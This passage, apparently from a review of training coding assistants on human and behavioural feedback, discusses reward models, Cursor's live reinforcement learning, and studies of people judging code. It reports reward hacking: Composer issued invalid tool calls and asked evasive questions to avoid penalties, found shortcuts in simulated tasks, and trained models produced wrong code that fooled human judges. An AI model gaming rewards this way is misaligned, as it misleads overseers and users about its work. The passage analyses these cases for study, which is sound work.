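A model can do well at this kind of selection and still be a poor source of rewards, as the earlier account of collapsed training showed. The two reward models in that comparison improved selection by almost the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points, but their AUCs differed by 0.095, and the one with the higher AUC was also about three times better calibrated. A well-calibrated model's scores match actual success rates, so about 90% of the attempts with a score of 0.9 succeed.

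A poor reward model also hurt performance on other tasks. On Terminal Bench, a benchmark of command-line work, an agent trained with a poorly calibrated reward model solved 15.0% of the tasks, while an agent trained on test results alone solved 30.0%. So the OpenHands critic's success at picking attempts doesn't mean it would be safe to use as a reward. Its AUC on SWE-bench Verified was only 0.62. Shum and colleagues' final model scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on the same problems, though with attempts by different agents.

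The best results came from combining the reward model with tests. With a score between 0 and 1 from the reward model, the combined reward was:

- 1 + score if the attempt passed the tests
- score if it failed them
- score − 0.5 if the agent didn't finish

The combined reward never gives a passing attempt less than a failing one, and it uses the score to rank attempts with the same test result. A model trained with this reward solved 54.8% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 51.8% for one trained with tests alone. The 15-problem difference could be luck, but the combined reward also came first on four other benchmarks.

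A score learned from engineers' feedback could take the same place in the formula. Versions A and B of the renewal fix both pass the visible tests, so the score would decide between them. An engineer who remembers leap days could supply information the tests lack.

### Written feedback

*Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that people's comments on code can help train a model. The comments came from annotators hired through the data company Surge AI, and the paper does not describe them as professional engineers. They were given short Python programs that had failed their tests, and wrote a few sentences on what was wrong with each one and how to fix it. For instance, one program should have added up the three smallest positive numbers in a list, and the annotator explained that it did not leave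 out zero and negative numbers. The annotators also repaired the programs. Each annotated program took 27 minutes and cost $23 on average.

Chen and colleagues used the comments in four steps:

1. They trained one copy of a small model to repair programs by following comments, using examples from 44 tasks.
2. This copy then repaired failed programs for 128 other tasks, with an annotator's comment for each.
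3. They kept one repaired program for each task where a repair passed the tests, which left 78 programs.
4. They trained a second copy of the model to write those 78 programs from the task descriptions alone.

On 100 new tasks, the share of programs that passed rose from 26% to 36%. Training on the annotators' own repairs gave 33%, but the 3-point gap between the two methods could easily be chance with so few tasks. Training on the benchmark's official solutions gave 22%, possibly because they looked less like the code the model usually wrote.

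Chen and colleagues also tried using InstructGPT, an OpenAI model of the time, in place of people, and got 25% at best. In a sample of 50 of its comments, 14% said the broken program needed no changes and 8% were irrelevant, while none of the human comments in a similar sample were irrelevant. However, InstructGPT wrote the repairs as well as the comments, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of human comments.

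The annotators explained failures that tests had already found, but their opinions never decided which programs were correct. Tests selected the failed programs at the start and the repaired ones at the end. Version A passes its visible tests, so it would not have been given to an annotator.

Chen and colleagues expected models' comments to catch up, and models can now write useful ones. In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained small critic models to give a coding agent written advice every five or ten steps. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the example critiques, then picked the best and worst of the trained critic's own critiques for a second round of training. The critic trained in both rounds raised six agents' scores on SWE-bench Verified by 5.6 to 16.0 points. No engineers took part, so written feedback can improve scores without human expertise, but the experiment didn't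 test whether engineers' critiques would have worked better.

### Preferences from engineers and from models

Software engineers made the code comparisons in *HelpSteer3-Preference*. Wang and colleagues at NVIDIA trained reward models on different parts of the dataset, and the results give a rough idea of what the engineers' comparisons add. On the coding part of JudgeBench, a model trained only on the code comparisons scored 54.8%, while one trained only on comparisons of science and mathematics answers scored 66.7%. A model trained on the whole dataset scored 71.4%, as did one trained on everything except the code comparisons.

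These percentages come from 42 pairs of programs, so each could be off by about 15 points, and they can't show which training data is best. But they give no evidence that engineers' comparisons helped the reward model recognise correct code.

The comparisons did affect how it responded to style. RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models, includes easy pairs, in which the better answer is also longer or more neatly formatted, and hard pairs, in which the worse answer is. The model trained only on code comparisons got 94.0% of the easy pairs right, the best result of all the reward models, but only 52.2% of the hard ones. RM-Bench also covers chat, mathematics and safety, so these results aren't only about code.

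Wang and colleagues suggest using the code comparisons alongside data about correctness, which seems right. They also trained Llama 3.3, a general-purpose model, with a reward model trained on the general, science and code comparisons together. Llama's score on the coding requests in WildBench rose from 51.7 to 62.0. WildBench uses a language model to grade answers to real users' requests, so the higher score may not mean that the code worked more often.

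Some research on developer preferences uses few judgements from developers. *Beyond Correct Patches* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes DPO-F+, a method for training a model to explain code repairs in a way that suits the reader. The programs to be repaired came from 53 novice programmers working on three introductory exercises. Three language models wrote the repairs and explanations, and GPT-4 scored the explanations for qualities such as clarity and completeness. An explanation counted as preferred if the repaired code passed the tests and GPT-4 gave the explanation an average score of at least 4.0. This process produced 6,284 training and evaluation pairs, and people reviewed a sample of only 100 explanations.

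The 200 developers in the study judged the results afterwards. Beginners preferred the explanations from DPO-F+ in 71.5% of comparisons, so GPT-4's scores seem to have captured something people like. The trained model also solved 14 more of the 300 problems in SWE-bench Lite than the original model did. But every preferred example in training had passed its tests, so Fang and colleagues can't attribute that improvement to preferences alone.

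### Learning from corrections at work

Professional developers routinely correct an assistant's code without being paid to annotate it. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used such corrections from developers at Tencent Cloud to train a code-completion model. When the assistant makes a suggestion, the system records the text just before and after the cursor, then tracks the code between them. When the developer moves to another file or changes the surrounding text, the system treats the code now between them as the right answer. A language model trims that code to a length the assistant could reasonably have suggested, and further checks by a model remove unsuitable examples.

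Developers accepted 35.7% of the trained model's suggestions, up from 25.7% before training. That is a substantial improvement in a real product, and the model also did well with users outside the company. But Dong and colleagues report no measure of whether the code was correct. They call the final code "verified" because developers are responsible for the outcome, but the system records only the code as it stood when the developer moved on. If the developer accepts version A and opens another file, training uses version A as the right answer. The trimming may also account for some of the rise in acceptance, since short suggestions are quicker to check.

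Corrections can also change an agent's behaviour without retraining it. Huang, Du and Lan (2026), in *Do Personalized Skills Help Coding Agents?*, turned developers' past conversations into written instructions that an agent reads before starting a task. They also describe TRACE, a related system that turns a user's corrections into rules and enforces them on later tasks. Their data came from 206 real sessions with 13 developers, but in the test a language model played the developer and another model scored the work out of 100. The simulated developer's follow-up requests matched the real ones completely in about 60% of cases and partly in another 30%, according to a model that compared them.

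Without instructions, the agent scored 65.3 on average. Instructions based on the same developer's history raised this to 67.6, and instructions based on a different, randomly chosen developer's history raised it to 67.8. A single set of instructions based on all developers' sessions scored highest, at 68.4, and the score stayed the same when Huang and colleagues left out that developer's sessions. Only this generic set was significantly better than no instructions in that comparison.

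Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from advice that would suit any developer. Personal instructions did better on the 12 tasks where the developer had at least six similar past sessions, beating no instructions by 10.2 points and the generic set by 5.7. Because this sample is so small, the result is worth testing again with longer histories, ideally with the real developers judging the results.

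## Learning from users of a deployed assistant

Dong and colleagues at Tencent Cloud trained their model on corrections that developers had already made. Cursor has gone further by putting a model into its editor, recording what people do with the output, and sending an updated model back to the same users within hours. It has done this with Tab, which suggests edits as a programmer types, and with Composer, its coding agent. SpaceX has since bought the company, as Cursor (2026) announced in August, and Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that the product became Grok Build on 30 November. The published accounts of both training systems are older and use the old names.

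### Accepted and rejected suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts a programmer's next edit whenever they type a character or move the cursor. The programmer can press the Tab key to accept the suggestion or ignore it. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025) report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, so Cursor collects acceptances and rejections very quickly.

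Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain were mainly concerned about suggestions that interrupt the programmer. Sometimes the programmer's next step is impossible to guess, and the assistant should suggest nothing. One remedy is a separate filter that hides unpromising suggestions. The three cite a 2022 analysis of GitHub Copilot, a competing assistant, which found one that hid any suggestion scoring below 15%. They wanted the Tab model itself to learn when to show nothing instead.

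In their simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns a reward of 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The expected reward is positive only when p, the chance of acceptance, is above 25%. A suggestion with a 40% chance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15, so the model does better by showing nothing in the second case. Cursor's actual reward is more complicated and also depends on the size of the suggestion and on jumps to other places in the code.

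Cursor trains Tab on these rewards with a policy gradient method, which makes actions more or less likely according to the reward they earned:

∇J(θ) = E[ ∇ log π(a|s, θ) · R(s, a) ]

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is the model's action (a particular suggestion, or nothing), and θ is the model's weights. π is the probability that the model takes action a, R is the reward, and J is the average reward. The symbol ∇ means the change in the weights that raises a quantity fastest, and E means an average. For each recorded suggestion, the training program computes the change in the weights that would make that suggestion more likely and multiplies it by the reward. It then averages the results.

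Accepted suggestions therefore become more likely and rejected ones less likely. Showing nothing earns a reward of 0, so it doesn't directly change the probabilities. But the probabilities have to add up to 1, so showing nothing becomes more likely as rejected suggestions become less likely.

The reward depends on whether engineers accept the code, not on whether it is correct. Suppose version A of the renewal fix is short but crashes for leap-day customers, and version B is longer. If 60% of engineers would accept version A and 40% would accept version B, version A gets an average reward of 0.35 and version B gets 0.15, so training makes the assistant more likely to suggest the version with the bug.

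The average in the formula covers the suggestions the current model makes. After an update, the old records come from a slightly different model, so they include reactions to suggestions the new model may rarely make and contain little about the ones it has started making. Cursor therefore wants on-policy data, meaning data from the model it is about to update, which it can only get by deploying each new version. For Tab, one round of deployment and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

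The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the old model showed 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would show 79 and users would accept 38.4% of them, which is again about 30. Rejections would fall from 70 to about 49. Users would have fewer unwanted interruptions, but the figures are what one would expect if Tab had mostly learned when to show nothing, so they don't show that its suggestions got better.

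Copilot's figures are similar. In November 2025, GitHub released a version of its next-edit model that showed 24.5% fewer suggestions and had a 26.5% higher acceptance rate. GitHub had trained it to imitate editing sessions from internal volunteers, then used a large reasoning model with written criteria to score its suggestions. The two products started from different baselines, so we can't use these figures to rank the methods, but live rewards evidently aren't the only way to get this kind of result.

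### Composer's five-hour loop

An agent's work is harder to score than a single suggestion, because the user may keep part of it, rewrite part of it and ask for more. Developers usually train agents on simulated tasks. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, point out that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person directing the agent. In March 2026 they described a way of training on real people instead:

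1. Cursor deploys a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens (words or parts of words) from users' interactions with it.
2. It turns users' responses into rewards.
3. It uses the rewards to update the model's weights.
4. It runs the new version on a set of test tasks and looks for significant regressions.
5. If the results are good, it deploys the new version.

The whole cycle takes about five hours, which keeps the data on-policy or nearly on-policy. Jackson and colleagues warn that older data would increase the risk of over-optimisation.

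Even fresh data is noisy. In simulation, an agent can make 16 or 128 attempts at one task, and training can compare them. A real user reacts to only one attempt, so a bad reaction may mean that Composer did badly or that the task was close to impossible. Cursor has to average over many interactions to tell the two apart. In an interview for Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Federico Cassano, the research lead on Composer 2, called live training "pretty inefficient" at present. He added that a model must be good before it goes live, because people won't use a bad one and so won't give feedback.

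Cursor tested the method on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, in which different users get different versions of a product at the same time. Jackson and colleagues report three changes:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Agent's edit persists in the codebase | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Latency (waiting time) | −10.3% |

None of these metrics measures correctness. As with code survival, edits with unnoticed bugs count as successes, and they prompt no complaints. Users may also complain less simply because they wait less. The post doesn't give sample sizes, margins of error, or how long an edit must last to count as persisting.

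Heule and Katz's *Continually improving our agent harness* describes two similar measures that Cursor uses to compare versions of the software around the model. The "Keep Rate", which resembles code survival, is the fraction of an agent's changes still in the codebase after fixed intervals. For the other measure, a language model judges from the user's reply whether they were satisfied.

Heule and Katz treat a pasted stack trace (the error report from a crashed program) as a reliable sign of failure, which seems right. They also treat the user moving on to the next feature as a strong signal of success. This is reasonable evidence of satisfaction but much weaker evidence of correctness, because an engineer who has just accepted version A also moves on to the next feature.

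The training loop checks correctness at the testing step. Jain (2026) explains in *How we compare model quality in Cursor* that Cursor's test suite, CursorBench, pairs its engineers' requests with the code they eventually committed, and that automated agents grade new solutions. This step can block an update that makes the code clearly worse, but it doesn't reward an update for making the code better, and it could miss small losses. If every update lowered the CursorBench score by a tenth of a point, too little to notice, a week of updates at five-hour intervals would lower it by more than three points. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would catch this gradual decline.

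### Two ways Composer gamed its reward

Jackson and colleagues disclose two cases of reward hacking. One involved tool calls, the commands Composer issues to read files or run programs. Cursor originally threw out any example with an invalid tool call, so Composer learned to issue invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail and never received the negative reward.

The formula for Tab suggests how this could happen without the model planning it. Failed attempts at hard tasks received negative rewards, so training made them less likely. Broken calls were never penalized, so they became more common by default, just as showing nothing did for Tab. Cursor fixed the problem by keeping broken calls in the data as negative examples.

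The other case involved clarifying questions. Part of Composer's reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a question when an edit was risky. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an edit earns 1 if the user keeps it and −1 if the user undoes it, while a question earns 0:

| Request | Chance the user keeps the edit | Average reward for editing | Reward for asking |
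|---|---|---|---|
| Clear and easy | 90% | +0.8 | 0 |
| Clear but hard | 30% | −0.4 | 0 |
| Ambiguous | 30% | −0.4 | 0 |

This reward doesn't distinguish between asking a question to clarify an ambiguous request and asking one to avoid a hard request. With these numbers, Composer would still edit on easy requests, but in practice the problem was worse. Jackson and colleagues write that the incentive never reversed, because of a quirk in the reward function that they don't describe, and that editing would have fallen steeply if they hadn't intervened. They noticed the decline through monitoring and changed the reward to stabilise the editing rate.

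This hack would also have improved one of the measures in the A/B test, the share of edits that persist. With 70 easy requests and 30 hard ones from the table, if Composer edits in every case, users keep 63 of the easy edits and 9 of the hard ones, or 72%. If it asks questions on all the hard ones instead, users keep 63 of its 70 edits, or 90%, although no edit is any better. A persistence rate is therefore hard to interpret without a count of how often the agent made an edit.

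Penalizing every question would be a poor fix, because some questions prevent bugs. For the renewal request, Composer ought to ask what should happen to customers who joined on 29 February. But the request looks clear and easy, and most users would keep version A, so under these rewards version A averages 0.8 despite its bug, while the useful question gets 0. A better design might score the whole exchange, including the edit that follows the user's answer. Even then, asking would score higher only if the user could tell that the later edit was better.

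### Whether real users expose cheating

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since it can score points through any flaw in how the product collects data or computes rewards. But they argue that cheating is also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation just gets a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get something done and are less forgiving, so each attempted hack becomes a kind of bug report. They add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it leads to a better model by definition.

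Most of the difficulty lies in the condition attached to that last claim. Both disclosed hacks happened with real users, and the reward still favoured the hacks. Cursor's staff noticed the switch to asking questions by monitoring the editing rate, but they don't explain how they found the broken tool calls.

Monitoring also works in simulated training. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes simulated tasks, some of which required the model to rebuild features deleted from a codebase. In one case, the model found a leftover cache file and worked out its format to recover a deleted function's signature. In another, it decompiled Java bytecode to reconstruct a third-party library's interface. Cursor found both cases with monitoring tools, without involving users.

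Users provide information that a simulation may lack. Someone who asks for a feature and gets a crash or a pointless question will probably complain or undo the work, and Cursor can record that reaction without having anticipated the fault. Jain reports that live tests catch output that an automated grader marks correct but that feels worse to a developer. The argument holds for faults that users notice soon, as long as the reward takes their reaction into account.

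User feedback is much weaker evidence about bugs that appear later. Composer's users typically respond within an hour of an edit. Suppose an engineer accepted version A on 26 March 2026, the day Cursor published its account, and the company had no existing customers who joined on a leap day. The bug could not show up until 29 February 2028. With an update every five hours, Cursor would have updated the model about 3,400 times by then, and it would have recorded version A as a success from the first day. Security holes can stay hidden in the same way, and nobody may ever trace them back to the edit.

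Evidence about correctness often arrives slowly, so waiting longer before assigning the reward would expose more bugs. Measuring the Keep Rate at later intervals partly does this. But on-policy training needs quick reactions, and a 30-day wait would make the data 144 updates old, the kind of staleness the five-hour loop is meant to avoid.

Evidence that arrives too late for the loop could still be useful elsewhere. Cursor Blame traces committed code back to the agent request that produced it, and Cursor uses it to find tasks for CursorBench. The tool could also link a bug fix to the edit that caused the bug. Cursor could then add the case to its test suite or use it to train a reward model, neither of which requires data from the latest version.

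Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because users will judge a complete outcome instead of a single edit. Clearer feedback seems plausible for obvious failures. But a finished feature contains more code to check than a single edit, so a subtle bug may be easier to miss.

### What later posts and other companies report

Cursor's later posts add little evidence that live feedback makes Composer's code more correct. Cursor released Composer 2.5 on 18 May 2026, according to The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026). Cursor attributes the model's improvement to more training, harder simulated tasks and new learning methods. It used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, and inserted short written hints at the points where the model had gone wrong. The announcement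 doesn't mention training on live users, so it doesn't help isolate the effect of their feedback.

Augment Code, another maker of coding assistants, made a stronger claim for behavioural data in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* (2024). It argues that paid annotation scales badly, because a person may need a day to understand a million-line codebase well enough to label one example. Asking programmers to choose between two suggestions would disrupt their work. Augment instead recorded sequences of text changes in developers' editors, trained a reward model on data from those editors, and trained its completion model against that reward model.

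Augment likens the gain to doubling the size of the model and to having ten times as much fine-tuning data, although the caption to its chart refers to doubling the training data. The benchmark is internal, and Augment doesn't explain what counts as an accurate completion. If accuracy means matching what the developer went on to write, a model could score well by reproducing developers' mistakes. The result is encouraging as a company's account of its own product, but it isn't evidence about whether the code is correct.

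GitHub's experience with Copilot shows the risk of relying on one measure. *The road to better completions* explains that GitHub originally optimised Copilot for the highest possible acceptance rate, which can favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. GitHub later added other measures, including the number of characters that users accept and keep. But an early round of reinforcement learning favoured long completions too strongly, and the model padded them with comments until GitHub added a penalty.

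The final model had a 12% higher acceptance rate and 20% more accepted and retained characters. GitHub also runs candidate models on projects with good tests and checks whether the code builds and passes those tests. This is closer to measuring correctness, but the gains GitHub reports from live use are only in usage and speed.

### Whose interactions companies use

Vendors differ in whose behaviour they may learn from. Since 24 April 2026, GitHub has trained on interactions from individual Copilot plans unless the user opts out (*Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service*, 2026). The data can include accepted or modified suggestions, surrounding code and thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. It can also include code from a private repository if someone uses Copilot on it. Business and Enterprise plans are exempt, so most feedback from professional teams on those plans is not used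 for training.

GitHub says this data will help Copilot suggest more accurate and secure code and catch more bugs. Its evidence comes from an earlier trial with Microsoft employees' data, and the only specific improvement it names is a higher acceptance rate in several programming languages.

Cursor may train on code, prompts and editor actions when its Privacy Mode setting is off, according to wording quoted in ConductAtlas' *Cursor Data Use & Privacy Overview*. Cursor's October 2026 privacy policy, which ConductAtlas also quotes, rules out training on users' inputs and the model's suggestions except in listed cases, such as when the user has explicitly agreed.

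Augment says that it never trains on customers' proprietary code and uses only internal data and contributions from people who opt in. Zed, which makes a code editor, asks for consent one conversation at a time. Rating a response counts as opting in, and Zed doesn't store unrated conversations. This gives users more control, but Zed gets feedback only from people who felt strongly enough to rate a response, and users can't report bugs they haven't noticed.

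## Controlled tests of whether people can tell correct code from wrong code

A controlled test can measure how many bugs people miss, which users' feedback doesn't show. The experimenter shows participants programs known to be correct or incorrect, without saying which are which, and counts how many of the incorrect ones they approve. Most such tests use short programs that the participants have no stake in, so the tests only approximate what an engineer does at work.

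### Students judging programs before and after training

Wen and colleagues tested how training a model for approval affects people's ability to judge the model's code. They first trained DeepSeek-Coder-7B, a small model, to imitate correct solutions to problems in APPS, a benchmark of algorithmic programming problems with about 34 tests each. They then used reinforcement learning, with the reward coming from the stand-in for human judgement described earlier, which gave 1 for passing a problem's two simplest tests and 0 otherwise.

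Wen and colleagues then hired 20 people to judge the programs, gave each ten practice programs, and dropped those who cheated or were careless, which left the ten students mentioned earlier. The judges had ten minutes per program and could write their own tests and run the code. They didn't know whether a program came from the model before or after reinforcement learning. A correct verdict given with full confidence earned $9, and a wrong one earned $1. A program counted as correct only if it passed all of the benchmark's tests, which the judges couldn't see.

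| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all verdicts that were wrong | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| False positive rate | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose by 14.3 points and the judges' error rate by 14.4 points, while correctness hardly changed. Each extra approval of a wrong program adds an error, and each extra approval of a correct one removes an error, so nearly all the extra approvals must have gone to wrong programs. Given these false positive rates, an approval multiplied the odds that a program was correct by at most 3.4 before training and 2.1 after it, and those maximums assume that judges never rejected a correct program.

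The judges spent slightly longer on the later programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't trying less hard. The error rate rose for nine of the ten judges, but with so few people the result is only just statistically significant (p = 0.049).

Wrong programs from the earlier model typically failed the first test a judge wrote, while those from the later model could pass every test. In one problem, the program must determine whether a cinema clerk who starts with no money can give change to everyone in a queue. The earlier model's program could look for a customer before the start of the queue, an error the judges spotted easily. The later model's program was also wrong, but it had no such obvious error and passed all five tests written for it. On another problem, a judge was certain that a program was correct, though it passed four of the judge's own tests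 and only 26.8% of the benchmark's.

The later programs were also harder to read, with fewer helper functions and more tangled logic. Judges who couldn't follow the code relied more on their tests, and the model had learned to pass that kind of test.

Wen and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a reward for passing all the tests, and had people judge its programs on 160 of the 250 problems. This time correctness improved, the false positive rate rose much less than in the main run, and the judges' confidence matched their accuracy better. So the weak reward in the main run seems to be much of the reason its wrong programs became so convincing.

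### The dispute over the training setup

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that bugs in the training code may explain much of the result. In the programming experiment, the training code cut problem descriptions off after 384 tokens, which truncated about a third of them, and limited the model's answers to the same length. A model trained this way might learn to write dense programs to stay within the limit, or complicated ones to cover requirements it can't see. Both habits would make its programs harder to judge, but they wouldn't come from the reward for looking correct.

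Their more serious objections concern a separate experiment in which the model answered questions about long stories. The model usually received too little of each story to work out the answer, and the reward model received none of it. Sounding convincing was therefore nearly the only way to score well.

Chandna and colleagues reran one version of the question-answering experiment. Using the original code, they reproduced the original pattern, with the training reward rising but accuracy not. They then supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and asked it to reason before answering, and accuracy rose to more than 70%. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, the model learned little, but the original pattern still didn't return. The choice of model or prompt therefore matters too, which makes the original finding look fragile. They didn't repeat the part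 with human judges or retrain the programming model.

Wen and colleagues replied that they had made the rewards flawed on purpose, to simulate supervisors who have limited information and too little time to check a long article. They said they had not instructed the model to deceive anyone or rewarded it for doing so. They added that popular training software commonly cuts off long inputs, and that many companies can't afford to train on them. They still regard the misleading behaviour as unintended, but accept that the line between intended and unintended behaviour is debatable.

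This is a reasonable defence of studying flawed rewards, but it gives less support for calling the setup standard, because a developer who found that the model couldn't see a third of its tasks in full would normally fix the problem before training.

For programming, I think most of the finding survives in a narrower form.

The ten judges approved nearly half of the wrong programs, whatever the cause. Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if the length limits explained most of the effect in programming. The run trained on all the tests also suggests that they don't, since it presumably had the same limits and yet misled people much less. So the experiment is fair evidence that a model trained to pass checks like a judge's own will produce wrong programs that the judge approves. It is little guide to how large the effect would be for an assistant trained on real engineers'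 verdicts, because the reward included none.

### Choosing the better of two programs

AI developers often ask engineers to compare two programs instead of judging one. *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) measured how well this works with 18 software developers, nearly all with more than two years of programming experience. The correctness test used 660 pairs of solutions to short Python problems. Each pair contained a correct human-written solution and a model's solution that had failed its tests. Other pairs differed in speed or security. Three developers judged each pair, and the majority decided.

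The developers scored 84.9% on correctness, 74.9% on speed and 59.7% on security. These scores give half a point whenever the developers made no clear choice. Separating out those cases gives a more informative picture:

| Difference between the programs | Chose the better one | No clear choice | Chose the worse one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct or wrong | 75.5% | 18.8% | 5.7% |
| Fast or slow | 69.6% | 10.6% | 19.8% |
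| Secure or vulnerable | 22.7% | 74.0% | 3.3% |

The developers rarely picked the wrong program when judging correctness. They did much better than the students, but their task was easier because the problems were short, three people voted, and one program in every pair was known to be right. Seeing two programs together also draws attention to where they differ. An engineer who sees versions A and B of the renewal fix side by side will probably ask why B has extra lines about 28 February, but one who sees only version A gets no such hint.

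The security result is more worrying. In about three quarters of the pairs, the developers saw no difference between a program with a known vulnerability and one without it, yet none of them reported low confidence in their security judgements. Training a model on these judgements would do little to make it more likely to produce secure code.

The models of the time had the opposite strengths. The best scored 68.9% on correctness but 99.5% on security. Those models are now two years old, so the comparison is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that people and models can miss different things.

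Careful judgement was also slow, taking each developer 7.8 minutes per pair on average. Liu and colleagues estimated that three verdicts would cost $6.10 even at California's minimum wage. When they instead asked which of two programs developers would rather use, only 145 of 309 tasks produced a pair without ties or conflicting answers.

In an earlier experiment by Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023), programmers with an AI assistant built on an early OpenAI coding model wrote less secure code than those without one, and were more likely to believe their code was secure. The assistant is long out of date, but programmers' approval would be least reliable as a training signal if they were more confident in worse code.

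One task in that experiment was to open a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) shows a plausible answer from ChatGPT that checks whether the file's full path starts with "/safedir". A file in "/safedir_old" also passes that check. The code works on every ordinary example, so to see the problem a reviewer has to consider what folder names an attacker might choose.

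### CriticGPT and paid reviewers

McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI tested whether a model could help people find bugs like this one. They trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that writes critiques of code, and compared it with contractors from the pool that supplied ChatGPT's training feedback. These contractors, who reported a median of five years' experience with Python, are the kind of people whose judgements train coding assistants.

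To get programs with known faults, contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's code and described each bug as if they had caught it in review. They checked that an existing critic model missed the bug at least once in three attempts, which pushed them to write harder bugs. Other contractors then reviewed the code. They could run it and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Finally, contractors compared critiques from people and models without knowing who or what had written each one.

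Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did. McAleese and colleagues show the catch rates only in a chart, without exact figures. They attribute the difference mainly to the contractors' shorter reviews, then to their lack of specialist knowledge, such as familiarity with certain Python libraries, and then to the difficulty of the bugs. They acknowledge that some people could surely beat the models.

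Inserted bugs may differ from the ones models naturally make, so the team also used ChatGPT answers in which a person had already found a clear fault. Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critique of these answers to a human one 63% of the time. However, they could prefer a critique that missed the bug, and longer critiques tend to look more thorough.

The models also invented more bugs and raised more nitpicks than people did. Training reduced this problem but didn't eliminate it. In one published example, CriticGPT commented on a short encryption program written by a person, and at least one of the problems it described did not exist. A reviewer who trusts such a comment may reject correct code or change something that already works.

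When contractors edited CriticGPT's critiques, they caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented ones. Their critiques beat those of unaided contractors 60% of the time. But the contractors mostly kept or deleted the model's comments and seldom added their own, so a bug that CriticGPT missed would often stay missed.

McAleese and colleagues took answers from ChatGPT's training data that one contractor had rated "flawless" and asked CriticGPT to critique them. When CriticGPT claimed to have found a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again with the critique, and in 24% of cases they agreed that the problem justified a substantially lower rating. In a separate check without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged.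 Most of the tasks also weren't about code. Still, a second human review would have missed many of these problems.

In another test, contractors had 20 minutes to choose between a passing and a failing solution to a hard competition problem, without being able to run the code. Their accuracy fell as the problems got harder, and critiques from an early critic model didn't help significantly. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing power for the task, since finding even one correct solution had taken many attempts.

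### Professional reviewers with AI help

Code review at work involves longer programs and more kinds of fault. *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment closer to that setting. The 29 participants averaged 11 years of programming experience, and all but one were working as professional developers. They did 72 reviews of Java and Python programs of 75 to 528 lines, into which the experimenters had inserted 48 faults. The code wasn't written by AI, and most of the faults made it harder to maintain rather than making it fail.

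In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4. In the rest, they started from a review that listed every inserted fault. The experimenters had prepared this review but presented it as automatic.

The developers kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 had raised. They found more minor problems than developers working alone, but no more serious ones, and they saved no time. Developers given the perfect list saved no time either, because they still had to understand each comment and check it against the code. The experiment had about 24 reviews in each condition, so it could have missed a moderate improvement in finding serious problems, but a large improvement seems unlikely with GPT-4.

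The AI reviews also changed where people looked. Developers working alone commented on many different parts of the code, while those given an AI review concentrated on the places it mentioned. A person who reads the AI review first is therefore less likely to find errors that the review missed.

More recent studies of AI-assisted review mostly don't measure whether reviewers can tell correct code from wrong code. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports a field experiment at the Swedish company WirelessCar, where developers tried two tools, one that reviewed the code upfront and one that answered questions on demand. They generally preferred the upfront review, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Evidence from Tufano and colleagues suggests that upfront review is also more likely to narrow developers' attention.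 *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) cites an experiment with over 200 engineers in which an AI assistant cut the average length of a review by 23%. Faster reviews are useful only if they catch as many bugs, and the reported figures cover only time.

The results on time are also inconsistent. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) cites an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests in which developers acted on many of the automatic comments, but pull requests took longer to close on average.

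*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked reviewers' eye movements to test whether they are more careful with code they are told AI wrote. Participants had up to ten minutes to review each of four Python files with inserted faults. All the code was human-written, but some sections, which varied between participants, were labelled as AI-generated. The label led people to spend more time without examining the code more closely. Labelling code as AI-generated therefore seems a poor substitute for a better way of finding bugs.

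AI reviewers have become much more capable since Tufano and colleagues ran their experiment. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, describe OpenAI's successor to CriticGPT, which can search a whole codebase and run code. In their tests, this access helped a model catch more critical issues and raise fewer false alarms. Engineers at OpenAI change their code in response to 52.7% of its comments. But the company deliberately gave up some bug-finding to avoid annoying people with false alarms. It wants comments that score well on this formula:

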